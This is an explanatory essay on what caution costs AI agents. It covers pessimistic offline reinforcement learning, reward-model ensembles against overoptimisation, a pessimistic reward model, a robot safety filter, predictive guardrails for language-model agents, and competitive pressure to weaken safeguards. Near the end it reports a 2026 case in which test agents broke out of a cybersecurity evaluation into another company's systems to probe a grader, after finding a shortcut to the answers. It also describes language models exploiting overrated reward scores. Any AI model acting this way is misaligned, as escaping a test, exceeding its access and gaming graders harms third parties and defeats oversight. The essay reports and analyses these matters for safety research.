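Most cautious agents can still act, but they may perform worse than an agent without the restriction for three reasons. They give up benefits that only an unprecedented action would bring, use computing power to consult many models, and block actions that would have done no harm.

In *Reinforcement Learning under Circumstances Beyond its Control* (2003), Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. An agent that judges each action by the worst outcome that could follow, however improbable, sees little difference between its options. If every route across a yard could end in a ditch, all the routes have the same worst case, and the agent has no reason to take the safest. Taking the worst case over world models is less extreme, because each model still weighs outcomes by their probability. Later work has found settings where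 this kind of pessimism improves performance.

### What the records cover

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent on a fixed set of records, without letting it try actions itself. Pessimism helps here because an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value will often pick one whose value is overestimated.

Suppose the car dealer's records show that message A went to 10,000 buyers, of whom 30 per cent bought a car. Fifty other messages went to one buyer each, and each has a true success rate of 20 per cent. At least one of those fifty buyers almost certainly bought a car. An agent that trusts its estimates therefore switches to a message with a recorded success rate of 100 per cent and loses a third of the dealer's sales. A pessimistic agent might subtract $1/\sqrt{n}$ from each recorded success rate, where $n$ is the number of buyers who received the message. Message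 A then scores 0.29, none of the others scores above 0, and the agent stays with A.

The general guarantee has a short proof. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest worst-case value over the plausible set, and suppose the true model $\mu$ is in the set. Then for any other policy $\pi$,

$$V^{\hat\pi}_\mu \;\ge\; \min_{\nu} V^{\hat\pi}_\nu \;\ge\; \min_{\nu} V^{\pi}_\nu \;=\; V^{\pi}_\mu - \Big(V^{\pi}_\mu - \min_{\nu} V^{\pi}_\nu\Big)$$

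The first step holds because $\mu$ is one of the models in the minimum, and the second because no policy has a higher minimum than $\hat\pi$. The bracket is the gap between the true value of $\pi$ and the lowest value that any plausible model gives it. If the records contain many examples of the situations $\pi$ leads to and the actions it takes there, any model that fits the records must predict the results of $\pi$ fairly accurately, so the bracket is small. Uehara and Sun (2022), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, proved a guarantee of this kind for a worst case over world models. Their bound on the shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, and it is larger for policies that the records cover less well.

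The records can cover $\pi$ even if nobody in them followed it from start to finish. If one salesperson handled first enquiries well and another closed sales well, the records may cover a policy that combines the two. A pessimistic agent could then outperform both, which a guarantee of matching a mentor doesn't ensure. But if the records don't cover $\pi$, the bracket can be as large as the whole range of possible values, which makes the guarantee trivially true.

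Many offline methods use a penalty for unfamiliar actions in place of an explicit minimum over models. In the simplest version, which *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) sets out, the agent lowers its estimate for action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\frac{C H \log(HSA/\delta)}{\sqrt{n_{s,a}}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n_{s,a}$ counts how often the records contain that action in that state, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $C$ is a constant. An action that never occurs gets the same penalty as one that occurs once. Take $C = 1$, ten steps, 100 states, five actions and $\delta = 0.05$. The penalty for an untried action is then about 115, while the most an agent can earn in an episode is 10 if each reward is at most 1. An action has to appear at least 133 times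 before its estimate can rise above zero.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) shows that, in environments whose behaviour is linear in a known list of features, no other method can guarantee a better result than the pessimistic policy from the same records, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and the length of an episode. This holds even if the records cover the environment poorly. The result only concerns guarantees, so a less cautious method may still do better in an environment where its guesses happen to be right.

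An agent that can experiment doesn't face this limit. If an untried message would sell a car to 60 per cent of buyers, a rival that tests it on a hundred buyers will discover that it works, while the pessimistic agent keeps sending message A. Some researchers have tried to combine optimism about opportunities with pessimism about dangers, but Ebtekar and Cohen point out that an agent in an unknown environment can't tell the two apart without additional assumptions.

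A prohibition should reduce performance less than this, because taking the worst case over harm doesn't block an action just for being unfamiliar. The experiments with reward models described next all apply caution to reward, so they may overstate how much a prohibition would reduce performance.

### Five reward models and their shared mistakes

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. After a while the language model finds answers that the reward model overrates, so the scores keep rising but the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

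In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested worst-case scoring with several reward models. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to measure when answers actually got worse. They then trained five much smaller reward models on its labels, using the same data but different random seeds, and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores.

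When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, this worst-case score prevented overoptimisation. The chosen answers were up to about 30 per cent better than those chosen with a single reward model, and up to about 75 per cent better if a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging the five scores still led to overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case score reduced overoptimisation, and Coste and colleagues eliminated it by also adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly lowered performance.

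So caution improved performance here, and the test did use the worst case over models. But there were only five models, all of people's preferences, and the method works only if at least one of them doesn't overrate the answer being evaluated. This condition serves the same purpose as the true-model assumption in the harm bounds.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that the condition often fails. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five separate pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on new answers, where two models from different pretraining runs ranked a different answer best out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's top-ranked answers. Ensembles did better than single models, especially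 when each member was pretrained separately, but all members shared some errors. For example, summaries came out too short when the training rewarded factual accuracy and too long when it rewarded quality, and assistants overused stock answer formats.

Suppose each of five reward models overrates one bad answer in five. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same bad answer with probability $0.2^5$, or 0.00032. Among 12,500 bad answers, all five would still overrate about four. If the five always make the same errors, they would all overrate the same 2,500, and using the lowest of their scores would give no more protection than a single model.

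Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum did worse than other ways of combining the scores, such as the average or the median. One reason is that the minimum gives a low score to answers the models disagree about, even good ones. Suppose an original answer deserves a score of 2 and the five models' scores scatter around that with a standard deviation of 1.5, while a dull answer deserves 1 and its scores scatter by only 0.2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the five scores averages about 0.26 for the original answer and 0.77 for the dull one, so taking the minimum favors the dull answer.

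### Between the average and the minimum

A designer doesn't have to choose between averaging and taking the minimum. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a score that covers both:

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

The average is over the reward models, and $\tau$ sets the degree of caution. The score is what the agent would get if an adversary could shift weight towards the models that assign lower reward, but incurred a penalty for doing so. A large $\tau$ makes the penalty large, which gives the ordinary average, and a $\tau$ near zero gives the minimum.

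If eight of ten models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, the average is 0.6 and the minimum is −1. The formula gives 0.18 with $\tau = 1$ and −0.84 with $\tau = 0.1$.

Another common rule penalizes disagreement between models by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average score. This can be more pessimistic than using the worst case. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the right amount to subtract is the variance divided by $2\tau$. In this example, with a variance of 0.64 and $\tau = 0.1$, the rule gives −2.6, which is far below the lowest score from any model.

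Hahami and colleagues attribute the minimum's poor results to the fact that it ignores every score in the ensemble except the lowest. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. The softer score also has a weakness for prohibitions that it shares with the average, since adding models under which the answer is acceptable raises it. Ten more such models would raise it from 0.18 to 0.51 at $\tau = 1$.

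### Training one reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, avoid the ensemble. They take an ordinary reward model and train it further, by a method they call PET, so that it gives low scores to whatever a system that exploits it would produce. The training minimises

$$\big(V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(r)$$

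Here $\pi_r$ draws several answers (64 in the main experiments) and keeps the one that reward model $r$ scores highest. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ imitates the training data. $V_r$ is the average score under $r$, and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the error of $r$ in predicting people's preferences. The first term lowers the score of the exploiting policy, $\pi_r$. The second keeps $r$ consistent with the evidence, much as a plausible set excludes models that the data contradict.

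The experiments used language models with a billion parameters to summarise online posts, and a larger language model compared their summaries with ones written by people. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, with and without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

| Reward model | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 7.2 |
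| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 40.8 |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to disastrous results, but the pessimistic one did not. The pessimistic method scored only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary method with the penalty. This difference is too small to show that pessimism improves summaries, but it suggests that pessimism needn't make them worse. Combining pessimism with the penalty lowered the score by nearly five points, because the penalty also ruled out good policies that were far from the original. In a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and the ordinary one with the penalty scored 91.8.

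PET approximates a worst case over models by searching for a single pessimistic reward model that fits the data. Its theorem has the same form as the offline guarantee. The resulting policy competes with any best-of-several policy the data cover, provided the true reward is among the models considered. But the constants are so large that, if rewards run from −5 to 5, the bound is uninformative until the data contain nearly 1.9 million comparisons, even if all its other terms are as favourable as possible. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

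### Widening the worst case when predictions fail

Robots offer a more direct test of caution about a world model. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), Cao and Bansal describe a safety filter that takes over from a robot's usual controller when danger is near. The robot's world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, $z$, and predicts the next one, $\hat z$. A learned function $V(z)$ is low when the robot is close to a failure it can't avoid. The filter judges an action by the lowest value near the prediction,

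$$\bar V = \min_{\|z-\hat z\| \le q} V(z)$$

and it sets the radius $q$ from the errors of recent predictions, up to a fixed limit. It starts at that limit, then narrows the search if the predictions prove accurate and widens it if they don't.

This method takes the worst case over states close to one model's prediction, not over models, but it avoids the weakness of ensembles, whose members can all make the same mistake. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. A rival filter relied on disagreement among several predictors, but their predictions stayed similar until the car crashed. The new filter relied on prediction error, which rose as soon as the car entered the area, and it steered the car away in time.

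The researchers tested the new filter on a simulated robot arm that had to shelve a globe without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. When the researchers made the world model's predictions less accurate, the new filter had the highest success rate. The filter based on disagreement failed less often than the new one, but it frequently stalled before finishing the task. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished under these conditions. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is less bad than a failure, because the robot can try the task again but can't repair a broken vase.

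They also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images reached the world model late, the filter saved twice as many failing throws as the best rival method. The filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the rivals, but that is still within the 67 milliseconds this robot has for each decision.

After its cautious start, the filter relies on small prediction errors as a sign that large ones may follow. This works for a skidding car, but would not help if the first wrong prediction were the one that caused harm. The method also has no formal safety guarantee.

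### Guardrails that obstruct more than they protect

The evidence is less encouraging for agents built on language models. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a world model that predicts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. In one version, the agents could ask for predictions as advice. In another, a guardrail blocked actions that looked unsafe based on the predictions, and the agent had to propose something else. The tests covered office-style computer work and simulated household tasks. Scores run from 0 to 100, and each cell gives the score without predictions, then the score with the blocking guardrail.

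| Agent | Safety, computer work | Completion, computer work | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 85.1 | 83.6, 82.4 | 23.0, 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2 | 20.4, 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 74.5 | 85.7, 77.3 | 28.3, 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 78.3 | 89.8, 85.2 | 27.5, 26.0 |

In computer tasks, the guardrail raised all four agents' safety scores by 3 to 10 points and lowered their task completion by up to 8 points. In household tasks, it helped only one agent and made the other three slightly or clearly worse. Advice alone was less useful and lowered two agents' safety scores in the computer tasks.

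Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions with misleading ones. When they inverted the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B, its safety score in computer work rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little will rarely break a rule, so a high safety score is poor evidence that a guardrail can recognise danger unless the agent also completes its work.

When the researchers checked the normal predictions against recorded runs, overall accuracy could be high even though the predictor missed many of the risky cases, and it missed more of them further into the future. Testing an action in a copy of the environment before allowing it also didn't stop the agents from breaking rules later in the task.

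None of this tests the worst-case rule, since each guardrail used only one predictor. Adding more might catch more dangers but also block more harmless actions. Suppose each predictor misses 40 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. If a single flag is enough to block an action and the errors are independent, five predictors together miss only 1 per cent of harmful actions but wrongly flag 23 per cent of harmless ones. If all five make the same errors, the rates stay at 40 and 5 per cent. The ensembles of reward models suggest that real predictors would fall between these two cases, but nobody has yet measured where.

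### Paying for more than one model

Even with only one predictor, the blocking guardrail in the study by Zhao and colleagues raised the average number of tokens per task in computer work from about 135,000 to 850,000 (6.3 times as many). In household tasks, the average rose by a factor of 3.15. Much of the increase comes from checking revised actions after the guardrail blocks the first attempt.

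The plausible sets in the harm bounds can contain far more than five models. If the true model has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the α set could contain around 10,000 models. If each added as many tokens as this single predictor did, one computer-work task would take about 7 billion tokens. No developer would pay for that, so a practical system has to search for the most pessimistic model, as Bengio has proposed, or let its models share most of their computation.

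Starting every reward model in an ensemble from the same pretrained model saves compute, but it makes the models' errors more alike. Coste and colleagues say their five-member ensembles need relatively little compute for this reason, but Eisenstein and colleagues found this arrangement less robust. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes full ensembles as too resource-intensive for modern language models and proposes a lighter version that did as well in initial experiments with less training time and memory. PET does most of its extra computation during training and needs only one reward model afterwards. Each of these methods saves resources by giving up some of the independence between models that a worst case over them relies on.

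### Rivals without a guardrail

A developer might accept these drawbacks if every competitor did too. Suppose two companies sell agents to car dealers, and one adds a guardrail that makes its agent use six times as many tokens and complete 77% of tasks instead of 86%. The dealers will notice the higher price and the unfinished work but not the deceptions the guardrail prevented, and the car buyers it protected don't choose the agent. Both companies might prefer that everyone be careful, but each gains customers by being a little less careful than the other.

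The company can also easily give in to competitive pressure while keeping the guardrail, by raising $\alpha$ or the permitted probability of harm, and nobody outside will see the difference until something goes wrong. This pressure applies only to caution that reduces performance, so no competitor has a reason to drop a pessimistic reward model that produces equally good summaries.

The usual reply is that failures reduce performance too. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had already found a shortcut to the correct answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by the shortcut. The grader checked only whether an answer was correct, so the attack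 could not have improved their results, and a guardrail that blocked it would not have lowered them. Earlier that month, heavy activity by the agents had stopped a service that the tests depended on, and OpenAI had to rebuild it.

The reply is convincing for failures that are frequent and that hurt the developer. Suppose caution costs a company 5 per cent of its annual revenue, and without it the company has a 10 per cent chance each year of a failure that costs a full year's revenue. Caution then pays for itself, but at a 3 per cent chance it wouldn't, even if the same failure cost other people ten times as much as it cost the company. A company also can't lose more than it owns. In a catastrophe, nearly all of the loss falls on others, so self-interest gives a developer the least reason to guard against the harms that the worst-case rule is best suited to prevent.
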